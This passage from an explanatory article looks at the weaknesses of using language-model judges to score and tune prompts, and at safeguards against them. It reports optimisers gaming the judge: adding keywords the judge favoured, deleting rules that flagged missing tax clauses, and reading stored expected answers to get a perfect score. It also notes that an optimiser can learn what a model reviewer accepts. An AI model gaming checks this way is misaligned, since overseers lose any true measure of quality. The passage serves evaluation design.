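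Even simple retries have this effect. When Netflix's judge rejects an explanation, the system rewrites it using the judge's reason, up to three times, and more than 75% of explanations eventually pass. Many of the rewrites may be improvements, and Kong and colleagues report no escalations over quality in a five-week test. But retries also give bad text more chances to pass. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of bad drafts and its errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of four bad drafts will pass.

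*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes worse problems from several months of running programs that automatically rewrote prompts to raise their scores in contract review, legal compliance and code quality. In one case, the judge favoured explanations containing certain keywords, and the program put them in every explanation. The share that passed rose from 23% to 80%, although the system was no better at finding defects.

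In another case, a data error had labelled contracts without required tax clauses as acceptable. When the system correctly flagged the missing clauses, this counted as an error, so the optimiser deleted the rules for checking them. Some systems with access to stored files found the expected answers there and scored 47 out of 47, compared with 68% without that access. The perfect score exposed the problem, because one of the 47 expected answers was nonsense that a system would not have produced without seeing it.

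Wahi also revised the rubric of a code-quality judge four times, but the judge didn't improve. Its exact agreement with the reference scores then rose from 43% to 52% when it had to explain its reasons before giving a score. That gain amounts to only five of the 54 code directories, which could be chance, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

Wahi recommends treating a model's verdict as advice and using several safeguards:

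- Ordinary code rejects changes that break the output format, add too many examples or tell the system to read files, even if a model approves them.
- The model that proposes a change can't see the test files, run the tests or apply the change.
- The optimiser never sees a separate set of held-out cases.
- The tests include a few impossible cases, so that a perfect score reveals cheating.

Over roughly 50 rounds, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the code checks and a model reviewer but lowered the score on retesting, in one case from 89% to 33%.

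There is little evidence that the safeguards preserve real quality. In the largest test, scores rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for tuning and 10.5 points on the held-out cases, but the second rise came from only two of 19 cases. Wahi acknowledges that most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, that each result came from a single run, and that all the models belonged to one family. The reviewer is also a language model, and the optimiser can learn from repeated rejections what the reviewer accepts.

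Held-out cases also need human labels, because if the same judge grades them, a trick such as adding keywords it scores highly will raise the held-out score too. The shop can have its returns manager grade random replies from the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and hide her grades from whoever is tuning the prompt. If the judge's score rises by ten points and her grades stay the same, the shop should keep the old version and look for what raised the judge's score.
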